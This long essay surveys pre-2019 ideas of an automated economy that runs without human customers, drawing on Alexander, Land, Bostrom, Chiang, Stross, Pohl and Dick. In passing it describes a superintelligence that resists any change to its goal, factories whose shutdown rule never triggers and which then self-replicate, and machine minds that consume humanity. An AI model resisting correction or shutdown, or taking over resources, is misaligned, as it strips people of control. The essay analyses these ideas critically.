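# Machine economies without human consumers: how they were imagined before 2019

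## What a machine economy without human consumers means

A machine economy without human consumers is a hypothetical economy in which automated firms go on producing, trading and growing although people no longer take part, even as customers. Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, gave the idea its best-known name in *Ascended Economy?*, an essay of May 2016. He used the term for an economy whose activity drifts further from human control until it has no relation to human wants. Such an economy could dig mines, lay railways and build factories full of robots, and its statistics would show healthy growth even though no person benefited.

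Alexander drew on Nick Land, a British philosopher who had been writing since the early 1990s about capital as an intelligence that grows for its own sake. In December 2017 two science fiction writers presented a similar idea. Ted Chiang's *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017) and Charles Stross's *Dude, you broke the future!* (2018), the text of a talk from that December, both described the corporation as the runaway machine that technologists feared AI would become. In both accounts, though, the corporation still has human customers. A firm can pursue a goal that no human shares and still need humans to buy what it makes, and much of the confusion about these texts comes from missing that.

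### Four places for people in a firm

People have four roles in the business of a car maker. They work on the assembly line and in the design office. They manage the company, deciding which models to build and which plants to close. They own it, usually through shares, and so collect the profit and can remove the managers. They also buy the cars. The same person may have several of these roles, like an assembly worker who drives one of the company's cars and whose pension fund holds its shares.

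Most people pay for cars with wages or income from property, so when a firm lays off its workers, some business loses customers unless the state or another benefactor replaces the lost income. People also have leverage over firms: workers can strike, managers can refuse to do something vile, shareholders can vote, and customers can stay away.

Alexander first listed these roles in his Slate Star Codex *Book Review* (2016) of *The Age of Em* (2016), by the economist Robin Hanson. He wrote that the economy needs humans "only as laborers, investors, and consumers", and he thought none of these roles was secure. Robots might work more efficiently than people, trading algorithms were already pushing out human investors, and most consumers, he said, were companies, governments and organisations. The list leaves out managers, but his main example, a battery company that loses its people one after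 another, includes them. He also had a real example of a firm without managers, The DAO (short for decentralised autonomous organisation, a body whose rules and funds sit in programs on a blockchain). It was an investment fund with no leader, which allocated money according to its members' votes. He did not find it very interesting yet, because algorithms could not make difficult business decisions. If they ever could, the result would be a fully autonomous firm, with software making the decisions and perhaps no human owner.

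In Hanson's book, people lose some of these places and keep others. He imagines that engineers will one day scan human brains and run them as software. These emulations, or "ems", would copy themselves in huge numbers and take over most jobs. As Alexander summarises the book, ordinary humans would be far too slow to do anything useful, but they would be the real winners because they would own savings in an economy that might double every day. Alexander pictures them as a "doddering Neanderthal aristocracy", spending on one cheeseburger what would keep thousands of ems in luxury for life. These people have no work and no say in management, but they remain owners and buyers, and the economy still serves them to some extent.

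Ems spend money too, so whether their economy has human consumers depends on whether they count as human. Hanson treats them as recognisably human. Alexander worried that employers would tweak them, with the equivalent of permanent stimulants or with direct control over their reward centres, until they neither had nor wanted any thought beyond the task at hand. He saw almost no interesting difference between that economy and one with nobody in it. "Without human consumers" can therefore describe a world where ems still earn wages but have no wants of their own for the economy to satisfy, as well as a world with nobody in it.

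### Final and intermediate demand

A steelworks sells steel to a car maker, which uses it up in making a car. Economists call that purchase intermediate demand. The car maker then sells the car to a family. This purchase is final demand, because the family wants the car for its own use and will not turn it into something else to sell.

Most trade already takes place between firms, because a single sale to a household has a long string of sales behind it. In an invented example, mines and power stations sell $6,000 worth of ore and energy to steelworks and chemical plants. Those sell $12,000 worth of steel and plastic to parts makers, which sell $20,000 worth of parts to a car maker, which sells the finished car to a family for $30,000. Sales between the firms total $38,000, compared with $30,000 for the sale to the family. Statisticians leave the $38,000 out of gross domestic product, the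 usual measure of an economy's size, because the price of the car already includes the price of the parts, which includes the price of the steel.

Alexander gave no figures for his remark that most consumers are not individuals. As the example suggests, it may well be true where supply chains are long, if purchases are measured by value. But it is weak evidence that firms could do without households. All $38,000 of business between the firms depends on somebody buying the car, and if families stop buying cars, the orders for parts, steel and ore stop in turn. To end their dependence on households, firms would need a closed production loop, in which they buy all their inputs from one another and sell all their output to one another.

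Final demand also includes investment. When the car maker buys a welding robot, it does not use up the robot in any one car, so statisticians count the robot as a final purchase alongside the family's car, even though no person wanted the robot for its own sake. An economy of companies selling robots to one another could therefore have plenty of final demand, as statisticians define it, with no human buyers.

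### Optimizers and paperclips

The other half of the vocabulary comes from writing about AI. An optimizer is any process that steers the world towards a goal, such as a chess program or a person saving for a house. Used loosely, the word also covers natural selection and a firm that raises prices and closes plants in pursuit of profit. An optimizer need not be conscious. *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), a reference entry, uses the word more narrowly, for a highly intelligent agent whose goals may be completely alien to ours and which could destroy us as a side effect, by consuming resources we need to survive.

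That usage draws on two of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's ideas, which he named in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). According to the orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a very intelligent machine need not have goals that a human would consider worthwhile. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with quite different final goals will tend to pursue similar intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources. Stross applied the second thesis to companies, arguing that whether a company makes electric vehicles, brews beer or sells life insurance, it has to bring in money or it will go bust or be taken over by a bigger company.

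The paperclip maximizer is the standard illustration of a capable optimizer with a worthless goal. It appears twice in a short paper by Bostrom (2003), *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He first remarks that a superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field, could have making paperclips as its sole goal and resist any attempt to change that goal. He later explains how this might happen. A well-meaning team of programmers makes a mistake in designing the goal system, and the machine turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. The machine does this by pursuing its goal extremely well, not by malfunctioning.

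Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, also has a claim to the idea. In March 2003 he described an AI bent on making tiny molecular shapes that resemble paperclips, in a message to a futurist mailing list called Extropians. In 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find a still earlier message of his. Bostrom probably wrote his paper at about the same time as the 2003 message, so it remains unclear who had the idea first. Many readers take the lesson to be that people gave the machine a bad instruction. According to the Alignment Forum, a site for research on making AI systems pursue what people want them to pursue, Yudkowsky has said he instead meant a case in which the makers specify some other goal and the machine's internal processes settle on one that looks arbitrary to any human.

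Stross's corporation fits Yudkowsky's version better than Bostrom's, because its founders set out to make cars or beer and it ends up pursuing revenue whatever they intended. Bostrom would have resisted the comparison. In the 2003 paper he denies that corporations are superintelligences, because they are not integrated enough to count as intellects and do much worse than single humans in many fields. His example is that you cannot have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

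A plainer difference is that the paperclip maximizer never sells its paperclips. It needs no customers because it takes metal without paying for it, whereas a company that made more paperclips than anyone would buy would run out of money and stop.

### The texts in order

- **1993 and 1994.** Land writes "Machinic Desire" and then "Meltdown".
- **28 May 2016.** Alexander reviews *The Age of Em*, a few days before the hardback comes out, and sets Hanson's future beside what he takes to be Land's.
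- **May 2016.** In "Ascended Economy?" Alexander expands on the idea after many readers question it.
- **2017.** Land publishes "A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism", with its means-ends reversal, the claim that improving the means of production has become the goal and human wants the means to it.
- **18 December 2017.** BuzzFeed publishes Chiang's essay.
- **27 December 2017.** Stross gives his talk at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference in Leipzig.

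Alexander acknowledged Land's influence, but he put the word "inspired" in quotation marks and warned that he might be misinterpreting him. Chiang and Stross started instead from Elon Musk's public warnings about AI, and both applied those warnings to the companies that Musk and his peers run. Two days after the Leipzig talk, the writer Cory Doctorow wrote on Boing Boing that he, Stross and Chiang shared the view that corporations are "slow AIs" which show what happens when people build machines to optimize for one kind of growth above every moral consideration.

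Alexander does not belong in that group, though he had written about corporations in similar terms. In January 2018 he answered Chiang in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. He accepted that companies and the feared AI have real similarities, but denied that this is a reason to dismiss the possibility of such AI. He pointed out that fusion power plants resemble stars, and nobody concludes from this that the future will never contain fusion power.

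### Inhuman goals and missing customers

Of the four writers, Chiang claims the least. He calls corporations machines that lack insight, the ability to step back and ask whether what one is doing is a good idea. But he grants that they "don't operate autonomously" and that the humans in charge of them are presumably capable of insight, though capitalism doesn't reward them for using it. His remedy is for companies to reconsider how they behave, which makes sense only while people still run them. Buyers and users appear throughout the essay, as the people whose data Facebook sells and the businesses that can hardly operate online without Google.

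Stross goes further on labour. He writes that a company keeps each employee only as long as that person can do the assigned task, and can remove even a chief executive who damages it. In Leipzig he put this more strongly than in his published text, saying that people keep their jobs only while they do them more efficiently than software. But a company that can replace any employee with another person still needs people. His corporations also need buyers. By his account, the car industry and its allies kill around one and a quarter million people a year on the roads as a side effect of the drive "to sell you a new car". Advertising, which he also calls a paperclip maximizer, depends on a working model of the human mind and competes for the 168 hours in each person's week, a supply it cannot increase.

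Alexander imagines an economy without human customers, but he has doubts about it. He reasons that the first companies must have sold to people, and later ones to companies that sold to people, so a loop of companies with no human customers should form only by accident. He also does not expect the future to look like this, because superintelligence would probably arrive before anyone had time to build a whole economy around it.

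Land is harder to classify. On Alexander's reading, Land claims that the economy as a whole acquires a sort of agency of its own until the drive for growth consumes everything else, and he does not regard this as a bad outcome. If human wants are only a means to growth, then any cheaper means could replace them, so the economy's detachment from consumers follows from Land's view of its goal. Anyone who doubts that an economy can have a goal will want a separate argument.

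Machines could also keep pursuing a human goal after people have stopped taking part. Alexander imagines a rich philanthropist who sets up an automated charity with a hard-coded preference for mathematical research. No living person need run it, own it or buy anything from it, but a human chose its goal and plenty of others would share it.

Pollution, bribery, the capture of regulators and the road deaths are evidence about whether companies pursue something people do not want, and Chiang and Stross have plenty of it. But it doesn't show whether companies could carry on without human customers, which depends on whether firms could find enough buyers among themselves to keep the mines and factories running.

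## Science fiction about factories and markets that outlast their customers

Science fiction writers took up the problem of the missing customer in the 1950s, decades before Land or Alexander wrote about it. Frederik Pohl and Philip K. Dick published stories about it in *Galaxy Science Fiction* within two years of each other. In Pohl's story a government orders people to consume, and in Dick's, automatic factories give their goods away and dig up whatever they need. Charles Stross returned to the problem in two novels, years before his Leipzig talk on corporations. The machines in *Accelerando* (2005) trade with one another, and those in *Saturn's Children* (2008) have become customers themselves.

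### Consumption by quota

Pohl's "The Midas Plague" (1954) takes place in a world where cheap energy and robots have made goods so plentiful that people struggle to use them up. A government Ration Board gives each household a quota of goods to consume and enforces it with ration stamps. The quotas shrink as people rise in society, so the poor spend their days consuming frantically while the rich may live simply. Morey Fry is poor, and his wife Cherry, who grew up in a well-off family's five-room home, finds the new life hard to bear. Morey consumes extra to spare her, but they still fall behind, so he sets his household robots to use up the quota for him. He expects to be punished, but the Ration Board adopts the idea everywhere.

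By the end of Frederik Pohl's "The Midas Plague", robots both make the goods and wear them out. People gladly give up consuming, the last thing the economy needed from them, because it had become their job. Pohl had worked as an advertising copywriter, and Economic Science Fiction's *Pohl, Frederik. 'The Midas Plague'* (2016) quotes the scholar M. J. Ryder, who finds in Pohl's fiction the idea that humans can behave like machines without any help from machines. Morey's evenings of consuming are mechanical enough that a robot can take them over.

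A statistician would also miss this arrangement. If the Frys pay for a pair of shoes, the national accounts record a household purchase whether Morey or his robot wears them out. Alexander's growing economy that benefits nobody could look like this from the outside, with every sale still going through a human household.

In Pohl's story, nobody simply makes fewer shoes because the quotas exist to avoid waste and support mass production, according to Black Gate's *Galaxy Science Fiction, April 1954* (2018), which adds that the story doesn't seem completely logical. *Galaxy*'s editor, Horace Gold, had offered the premise to almost all his regular contributors, and every one of them, including Pohl, told him it lacked credibility, according to the story's description on OverDrive, a library e-book service.

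Interweave Consulting's *Rent Seeking in SF* (2025) points out that unwanted output in a market system would lead to bankruptcies, idle plants and falling prices. Factories would close until supply matched demand. Pohl's factories escape this because the Ration Board stands between them and their customers, who are not allowed to refuse the goods. The system therefore depends on a political decision, which the Board could reverse at any time.

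In 1983 Pohl gave this world a history by putting the story into a book, *Midas World*, with a new opening chapter about an inventor who perfects the fusion reactor and expects it to bring universal peace. According to EBSCO's summary, *Midas World* (2019), powerful corporations then seize the invention and encourage senseless consumption for profit. This history explains the cheap energy but makes the quotas harder to understand. A company can profit from persuading people to buy more than they need, but it's much less clear what it gains from people who would pay to be excused from the quotas.

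### A shutdown rule that never takes effect

Dick's "Autofac", which Fandom's *Autofac* reproduces, came out in *Galaxy* in November 1955. At the start of a world war, an Institute of Applied Cybernetics built a planetwide network of underground factories to supply the population, and gave it first claim on raw materials. After five years the war is over, and the people who might have switched off the factories are dead. The story has no Ration Board. Driverless trucks still deliver food, clothing, razor blades and radios to the surviving settlements, free of charge, and the network has used up half a dozen basic minerals.

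The survivors want to run industry themselves, and the story opens with three of them trying to get the network's attention. They smash a delivery, and the truck unloads an identical one. They put the second load back on the truck, and the truck tips it out again. Then they spit out the milk in disgust and write on the complaint form that it is "pizzled", a made-up word. The network cannot look the word up, so it sends a talking machine to investigate.

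One of the men, O'Neill, tells the machine that the war has ended and that nobody needs the network any more. It replies that shutdown is "not geared to begin until network production merely duplicates outside production". Sampling shows no outside production, so the network carries on. The rule makes sense in wartime, since it stops the factories from abandoning people who cannot yet feed themselves. But the survivors need machines and raw materials to start producing, and the network has them. Beyond the network's reach, gaunt squatters try anyway, nailing together bits of rubble with their bare hands, and get nowhere.

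Unlike the paperclip maximizer, the autofac has the goal of meeting human needs, and it pursues that goal faithfully, down to the synthetic milk that its original instructions describe as essential to the human diet. It also isn't especially clever. The talking machine warns its hosts that it is "purposeful" but incapable of conceptual thought. People have lost control of the autofac, even though its purpose is still a human one, because the definition of need is stored on tapes that no living person knows how to change.

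The settlements send orders to the autofac network, which compares them with its own estimate of what they need, but no money changes hands. Each factory mines its own ore and repairs its own machines within its own territory, and the factories ordinarily operate independently. The network has many of the physical properties of a closed production loop, but it doesn't need customers' money and is limited by the supply of minerals.

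O'Neill uses that limit to destroy it. The Detroit and Pittsburgh factories are both short of tungsten, so the settlements collect surgical instruments, cutting tools and light-bulb filaments and pile them at a point equally far from both. Pittsburgh's carts arrive first. Detroit's search machines ram them, both factories send reinforcements, and within hours the carts are carrying guns. The settlements receive a notice suspending all shipments, and the other factories soon take sides.

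The factories therefore stop making consumer goods first, and for over a year they make weapons to use on one another. Meanwhile the settlements sink into what Dick calls semibarbarism, with horse-drawn carts, homemade tools and coarse cloth. The New York factory loses its transmitter, and its vehicles drive in circles until they crash. At Kansas City, where O'Neill lives, a missile follows a nearly empty ore cart through the factory gate. When the men climb down into the wreck hoping to salvage machinery, they find one sealed level still working. It is firing metal pellets into the sky at random angles, and each pellet contains microscopic machines that begin to build a miniature copy of the factory.

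Dick said in 1976 that he had been thinking of fully automated factories developing the survival instinct of living things. The factories in "Autofac" don't have this instinct at the outset, but a war destroys whatever is on the surface, and the part that makes copies survives. Dick leaves open whether the new factories will deliver milk. The character O'Neill wonders whether some of the pellets could leave the Earth and spread the network through the universe, where it would have no customers.

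Pohl used a similar device in "The Waging of the Peace", in which a new president bans advertising but buried automatic factories keep making consumer goods. Dick's title has lasted better, and *The Autofac Era*, a much later essay on the web forum LessWrong, takes its name from his story.

### A market that outpaces people

Pohl and Dick both keep their factories going by fiat. In *Accelerando*, Stross (2005) tries to get the same result from competition. The novel consists of nine linked stories about three generations of one family, beginning early in the twenty-first century with Manfred Macx, a "venture altruist" who gives business ideas away. In the second story he goes to Rome, intending among other things to "set the companies free", by which he means companies that run as software and can act for themselves.

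His descendants live with the consequences. Trading programs and automated companies have evolved into minds that the human characters call the Vile Offspring, which trade in a market called Economics 2.0. Money as people know it has gone. The traders use elaborate contracts that refer directly to what each party wants and experiences, and even the family's robot cat, which is much cleverer than its owners, distrusts these deals. Unaided humans have little chance in this market, because the other side can model their wants better than they can, offer terms that exploit them, and move on to other deals before the humans finish reading. To keep up, humans would have to replace so much of their minds with software that it is doubtful they would still be the ones profiting.

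Nobody directs this economy, and its buyers are the traders themselves. Competition keeps it going, since any trader who considered human interests would lose to one who did not. Stross has shown little sympathy for readers who find the book cheerful. He wrote that capitalism eats everything until human beings are "a fat, slow-moving, tasty resource – like the dodo". Most of humanity dies in the background of the novel, and the Vile Offspring later bring people back in mutilated form.

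Marszalski's *Speculations on the Future of Economic Models* starts from the assumption that the novel overturns, that an economy is a social activity whose first purpose is to satisfy the needs of natural human beings. Mercantilists, Marxists and Keynesians all shared this assumption, though they disagreed about nearly everything else. Economics 2.0 still has parties with wants, so it could be as busy as any earlier market, but those wants are no longer human.

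Stross does not let the machines prosper forever, either. Utopia or Dystopia's *Accelerando I* recounts how Manfred's daughter Amber travels to an alien communications router outside the solar system and learns that most civilisations that reach this stage collapse after consuming themselves and the species that created them. The remnants stay close to their star in a closed network. Amber's family, by now living around Saturn, founds a political party to persuade people to flee the Vile Offspring, who have already consumed the inner solar system. The companion essay, Utopia or Dystopia's *Accelerando II*, argues that the novel is both a satire of present-day economics and a model of how technological civilisations develop, based on the Kardashev scale, which ranks them by the energy they can tap. On that reading, the Vile Offspring are an ordinary stage that most species go through, and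 humans are the latest to reach it.

### Machines as the customers

In *Saturn's Children*, humanity has died out and every character is a robot. Humans built the robots to obey and left behind a legal system that treats them as property, and the robots still live under it. A rich minority, the aristos, own most of the others and control them through implanted chips. A robot can stay free by controlling the company that legally owns her, as Freya, the narrator, does. Her makers designed her as a companion for human lovers, but she first woke up after the last human had died.

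Here the aristos give the orders. The customers are robots who need energy, spare parts and passage between planets, and who must earn money or belong to someone who has it. Of the four works, this one has the least exotic answer to who buys. The robots are both workers and households, so final demand never disappears. A steelworks could sell to a car maker that sells to robots, much as car makers sell to people today.

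The robot society in Charles Stross's *Saturn's Children* (2008) is nasty, and its inhabitants have desires that no longer make sense. Freya, the narrator, most desires humans, who are extinct. Much of the plot concerns attempts to bring a human back to life, because the robots would have to obey that person, and whoever controlled the human would control everybody else. In the sequel, *Neptune's Brood* (2013), set around the year 7000, *Homo sapiens* has been resurrected three times but remains an insignificant species known as the Fragile, and "humanity" now means the machines.

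These robots raise the same difficulty as Hanson's ems. If they have desires and can suffer, an economy that serves them still serves somebody, even with no humans left. Economics 2.0 is bleaker, assuming the Vile Offspring cannot enjoy what they acquire.

### Breakdown, prices and beginnings

Alexander's ascended economy builds its mines and railways smoothly, and its statistics stay healthy throughout. Dick's network, by contrast, runs out of tungsten, loses contact with its vehicles, splits into sections that try to survive separately, and spends its last year bombing itself. An automated economy could fall apart while people still depend on it, though a reader of the essays could easily conclude that it must either serve people or grow without limit.

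The stories also include people who live near the factories. In "Autofac", three men wait by a road for a delivery truck they hate but depend on. After the deliveries stop, O'Neill looks at the ragged settlement and asks whether this is what they wanted. His neighbours had wanted control over production, but by destroying the network they lost their free goods without gaining that control. Strikes and boycotts are useless against the autofac, because it employs nobody and responds to a refused delivery by sending another.

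The stories are much weaker on prices. If Detroit and Pittsburgh had traded, the shortage would have pushed up the price of tungsten, and each factory would have had a reason to use less, find a substitute or buy scrap from the settlements. In Dick's network, the shortage appears only when two machines reach for the same heap. Because his factories cannot bargain, we learn little from their war about firms that can. Pohl's Ration Board overrules prices. Stross does include a working market in *Accelerando*, but he describes it from the point of view of characters who can't follow it, which suits a novel but gives economists nothing to check.

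Nobody owns the autofac once the Institute has gone, and no court exists to award it to the survivors. Of these works, only *Saturn's Children* deals with ownership at length. In the novel, the old property law still works after the last human owner has died because the robots go on obeying it.

The largest gap in these stories is how such an economy could begin. Dick starts with a war, which gives a government good reason to build factories that ignore interruptions. Stross's robots inherit their economy from extinct humans. Neither has to show how an ordinary company that depends on human customers comes to have none. *Accelerando* attempts this, but the novel skips years between chapters, and the companies are already trading among themselves when the story resumes.

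## Nick Land on capital as an intelligence that grows for its own sake

Nick Land describes how a machine economy begins, which the novelists mostly skipped. In his account, it began about five centuries ago, when trade and industry started to strengthen each other, and nobody built it on purpose or inherited it from an extinct species. He sees capitalism as its early stage, in which people still take part. Tuomas (2022), in *Akseleracijos ekstazė*, an academic article on capital in Land's philosophy, quotes him as saying in a 2017 interview that capitalism and artificial intelligence are the same process.

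In plain terms, Land argues roughly that growing trade makes it worthwhile to build better machines, and that better machines produce more to trade. Competition forces each firm to reinvest its profits in machines or lose to firms that do. In his account, improving the machines becomes the purpose of the process, and satisfying human wants is only a way of paying for it. People remain part of the process for as long as the machines can't run it without them.

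Land has written versions of this idea for thirty years. *Fanged Noumena* (2011), a volume of his collected writings, includes "Meltdown" and "Machinic Desire". D'Ancona's *Nick Land the dark magus of AI* dates "Machinic Desire" to 1993. Both texts are full of coined words and borrowings from cyberpunk novels. Guariento's *Introduzione al pensiero di Nick Land* (2017) classes them as "hyperstitional texts". Land's circle used "hyperstition" to mean a story that helps to make itself true. His blog *Xenosystems*, begun in 2013, and his 2017 introduction to accelerationism are plainer only by comparison. Accelerationism is the view that capitalism should go faster instead of slower.

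### Trade and industry feeding each other

In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, Land starts from the difference between negative and positive feedback. A thermostat uses negative feedback. When the room gets too warm, it turns the heating down, so the temperature stays roughly constant. In positive feedback, a change produces more of itself, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound builds to a howl. Land thinks modern history works by positive feedback. Commerce and industry, he writes, "mutually excite each other in a runaway process".

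When a cloth maker buys a better loom, cloth gets cheaper, more people buy it, and merchants find it worth shipping to towns that used to weave their own. Sales in the larger market then pay for a still better loom. Nobody has decided that looms should go on improving forever. Land writes that this loop "grows in order to grow" and calls it nihilistic because it refers to nothing outside itself.

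As history, this is the least controversial part of the argument, but a loop of this kind need not grow without limit. In "Meltdown" Land lists the dates at which he thinks modern history speeds up: 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011. The first gap is 256 years, and each later gap is half the one before it, down to a single year. If the halving continues, the remaining gaps add up to one year, so the series ends in 2012. Land then predicts that nothing human will survive the near future. Tuomas observes that Land was obviously wrong.

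Ordinary positive feedback doesn't produce a deadline like this. Savings at a fixed rate of interest double at regular intervals and never become infinite on a particular date. A deadline requires the growth rate itself to keep rising, and nothing in the loom example shows why it would. Land says his dates follow a logistic curve, but in mathematics a logistic curve starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off, so it has no deadline either.

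Tuomas also points out that an economy contains feedback that dampens change as well as feedback that amplifies it. The French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, whose *Anti-Oedipus* (1972) is Land's main source, wrote that capitalism restores what it dissolves. For example, global trade weakens borders, and then politicians win elections by promising to strengthen them. Land discusses both kinds of feedback, but Tuomas thinks he follows only the kind he likes. Half of Land's loop is also selling, and he doesn't specify in his summary who buys once people have dropped out.

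### Profits that have to go back into machines

The phrase "means-ends reversal" comes from an argument on Land's blog. According to *Book review: Xenosystems* (jessicata, 2024), posted on the forum LessWrong, Land uses a post called "Monkey Business" to answer Michael Anissimov, another blogger, who had written that the economy should serve something beyond itself. Land replies that in the modern world, tools that people made for other purposes have come to dominate society, and accumulating resources has become an aim in itself.

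Land thinks the alternative to capital growing for its own sake is "monkey business", the pursuit of sex and status that evolution has built into us. He thinks capitalism spreads by disguising itself as a better way of pursuing them. A man buys a sports car to impress people, and his money pays for a better car factory. In another post, "Romantic Delusion", Land calls organising society to meet human needs "a degraded perversion".

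These posts state that the reversal has taken place. In the interview *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, Vincent Lê, a philosopher who has written on Land for years, explains more clearly why it should. He offers Land a two-part definition of capitalism. The first part is the means-ends reversal, in which competition compels producers to spend the vast bulk of their profits on better means of production instead of on themselves. The second is competitive selection, in which many firms try different technologies, and lower costs and higher profits show which of them were real improvements.

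Suppose two bakers each make a good profit, and one buys a boat while the other buys a faster oven. After a few years, the baker with the faster oven sells cheaper bread, and the other has to sell the boat and buy an oven, or close. The town ends up with better ovens and no boats, even if neither baker cares about ovens for their own sake.

Land had said something similar about the rich in "Meltdown", where investors profit from the system only by following its rule of maximizing profit, which pushes aside unproductive spending. He also noticed that each part of the system encourages people to spend as lavishly as possible, while the system as a whole needs them to hold back. For example, a shoe company wants everybody to buy shoes, but it also wants to pay its own workers, who buy other companies' products, as little as it can. Land calls this schizophrenia and doesn't resolve it.

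The argument depends on fierce competition, which is often absent. A baker with the only shop in the valley can keep the boat. Owners of large companies take out dividends and spend them. Most of what an economy earns is also paid out as wages rather than reinvested as profit. In the United States, household spending makes up about two thirds of gross domestic product. The pressure Lê describes is real, but the economy still mostly produces things for people.

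Land tells Lê that he endorses most of this account, but asks where it all went wrong. He says governments treat capitalism as a goose that lays golden eggs, and spend the eggs on social projects instead of feeding them back into capitalism. Lê had argued that capitalism in his sense is a necessary condition of any goal-directed intelligence, so politics can slow it down but can't stop it. In Land's history, capitalism's success is much less assured. He describes it as a breakout that most societies have worked to prevent, and says it escaped in northern Italy because rival city-states couldn't agree to suppress it. An engineer whom one city turned away could sell his invention to its enemy. In his view, China contained capitalism extremely well for centuries and might do so again.

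This is a large concession. If a government without serious rivals can contain capital, then the means-ends reversal depends on particular political conditions, and different conditions could undo it.

### People as a temporary host

In "Machinic Desire" Land uses a theory about the origin of life to show how something could outgrow what it depends on. DNA is too complicated to have arisen by chance, but natural selection could hardly have built it unless something was already copying itself. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith suggested that clay crystals did this first. Crystals varied, and some kinds lasted better than others. Organic molecules started as parts of this process, gradually took over the copying, and eventually did without the clay. Land quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who retells the theory and adds that a similar change is now under way.

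Land treats people as material for capital to shape and replace. "Meltdown" describes industry breaking work into smaller and more exact steps, from pedals and levers to the timed movements of the production line, and then to artificial environments that record a worker's slightest adjustments. Records precise enough to manage a worker also give an engineer much of what is needed to replace that worker. Human owners also matter less. In "Machinic Desire", Land writes that shareholding has become so scattered and anonymous that human ownership means as little as democratic sovereignty.

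In 2017 Land summed up this view by saying that mankind is capital's "temporary host, not its master". The remark makes two claims that need different evidence. "Not its master" describes the present, and anyone who has lived through a financial crisis may be inclined to accept it. "Temporary" is a forecast that capital will stop needing humans, which doesn't follow from the first claim because capital could be outside human control and still depend on humans.

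Tuomas rejects the forecast, arguing that capital can't circulate without human labour and that workers can still strike. Land doesn't accept that labour stands outside capital. In "Meat", another essay in *Fanged Noumena*, he tells the reader that "where the machinery was incomplete is you", which treats a worker as filling a gap in the equipment. But this doesn't show that machines will fill that gap. For the clay analogy to hold, machines would have to do everything needed to make more machines, including mining the ore and repairing the power lines. Early in 2022, Tuomas wrote that machines were often more efficient than people but not cleverer, and that part of his case has weakened since. His point about strikes holds as long as any step in making more machines needs a person.

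According to Tuomas, Bitcoin is Land's best example of capital doing without people. Its program issues money and records payments, with no bank or government in charge. But people still build the computers, buy the electricity and want the coins.

### The invasion from the future

In the best-known sentence of "Machinic Desire", Land writes that what people take for the history of capitalism is "an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligent space", which has to build itself out of its enemy's resources. D'Ancona calls the understanding of time behind this near-mystical and finds "retro-causality" in it, meaning that later events cause earlier ones. Land has not dropped the idea, and tells Lê that capitalism "has already taken the future and is flowing back to us".

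Because Land thinks causes can run backward in time, he treats banks, shipping routes and computers as parts of an intelligence that will be completed in the future, much as timber and pipes are parts of a building that makes sense only once you've seen the plans. If the finished intelligence already exists in the future, its arrival is certain, and those who resist it can only delay it. Land compares this to the Calvinist doctrine that God has settled everything in advance. Both views make human choice difficult to explain, and he admits that Calvinism never managed to do so.

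Land offers no observation that would distinguish an invasion from the future from an ordinary trend. But a good deal of the idea makes sense without backward causation, because people act on expectations. Investors pay today for a factory that doesn't exist yet, and their money gets it built. In "Machinic Desire", Land describes money moving away from metal and towards credit, which is a claim on future income. Hyperstition works the same way. *Hyperstition Myth Science Cyclops* quotes a definition by the political theorist Alex Williams: narratives "able to effectuate their own reality through the workings of feedback loops". A company that raises a billion dollars by predicting a new machine is more likely to build it.

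Without the time travel, Land is describing a trend that people strengthen by believing in it, but that could still stop. Their expectations can be mistaken, as investors in many bankrupt railways found out, and a frightening enough story may lead people to prevent what it describes.

### Whether capital has a goal

Firms may have to reinvest, and machines may keep improving as a result, without capital itself having a goal. Managers and investors have goals, and an investor may want a house or a pension. But Land doesn't think personal motives explain much. He argues in "Machinic Desire" that greed is an obsolete category, and that nothing could be more impersonal than a rich investor striving to double ten billion dollars.

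But then it's unclear who or what has the goal. Selection can produce what looks like a goal without anyone having one. Peppered moths in industrial England became darker over generations because soot had blackened the trees and birds ate the pale moths that stood out, but no moth was trying to become darker. In the same way, firms that reinvest outlast firms that don't, and an economy made up of the survivors looks as if it is trying to grow. Biologists call such goal-like behaviour teleonomy, and in "Meltdown" Land applies the word to capital.

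Land's later language is stronger. "Teleoplexy" (2014) is named after his word for self-reinforcing intensification, and Tuomas reads the recent writings as saying that capital is heading for a definite destination, the takeoff of machine intelligence. But Land adds no new mechanism that would turn the moths' apparent purpose into a real one. Reinvestment under competition shows that capital behaves as if it had a goal, and I can't see that it shows more.

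Whether capital pursues a goal or is only shaped by selection may hardly matter to somebody who loses a job to a machine, but it matters a great deal for what people can do in response. Bostrom's paperclip maximizer resists any attempt to change its goal, because it can work out that a different goal would mean fewer paperclips. Moths didn't resist clean air, and the pale ones came back when the soot went. If capital is like the moths, a law that changes which firms survive will also change what the economy seems to pursue. Particular companies will lobby against the law, but that is people defending their own interests, just as Land's engineers moved between Italian cities to take a better offer.

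Lê takes the other side and calls politics an AI safety project, an attempt to control a superintelligence that already exists in an early form. Land agrees that AI safety and anti-capitalism are closely analogous. The comparison works if capital can understand and outmanoeuvre the people regulating it. So far, individual companies have been able to do this, sometimes very well, but the economy as a whole has not.

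Land could reply that capital is intelligent in some other sense. His post "What is Intelligence?", as jessicata summarises it, defines intelligence as whatever creates local order by correcting its behaviour according to results. Markets fit this definition because losses shut down firms that guess wrong, but a thermostat also corrects itself according to results. Jessicata thinks such feedback is necessary for high intelligence and doubts that it is enough.

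The philosopher Ray Brassier, a former student of Land's and co-editor of *Fanged Noumena*, takes the same worry further in an objection reported in *Escape Velocities* (Williams 2013). He objects that Land treats thinking as one more process in the world, not sharply distinct from the others. If so, everything thinks to some degree, and there is nothing special about capital doing so. Brassier adds that such a view can't explain why some thoughts are correct and others are mistaken. The closest Land's 2017 essay comes to an answer is the line "The process is the critique", meaning that capital tests ideas by escalating and theory can only follow. But a false idea can win that kind of test for a long time, so the test doesn't explain what makes an idea true.

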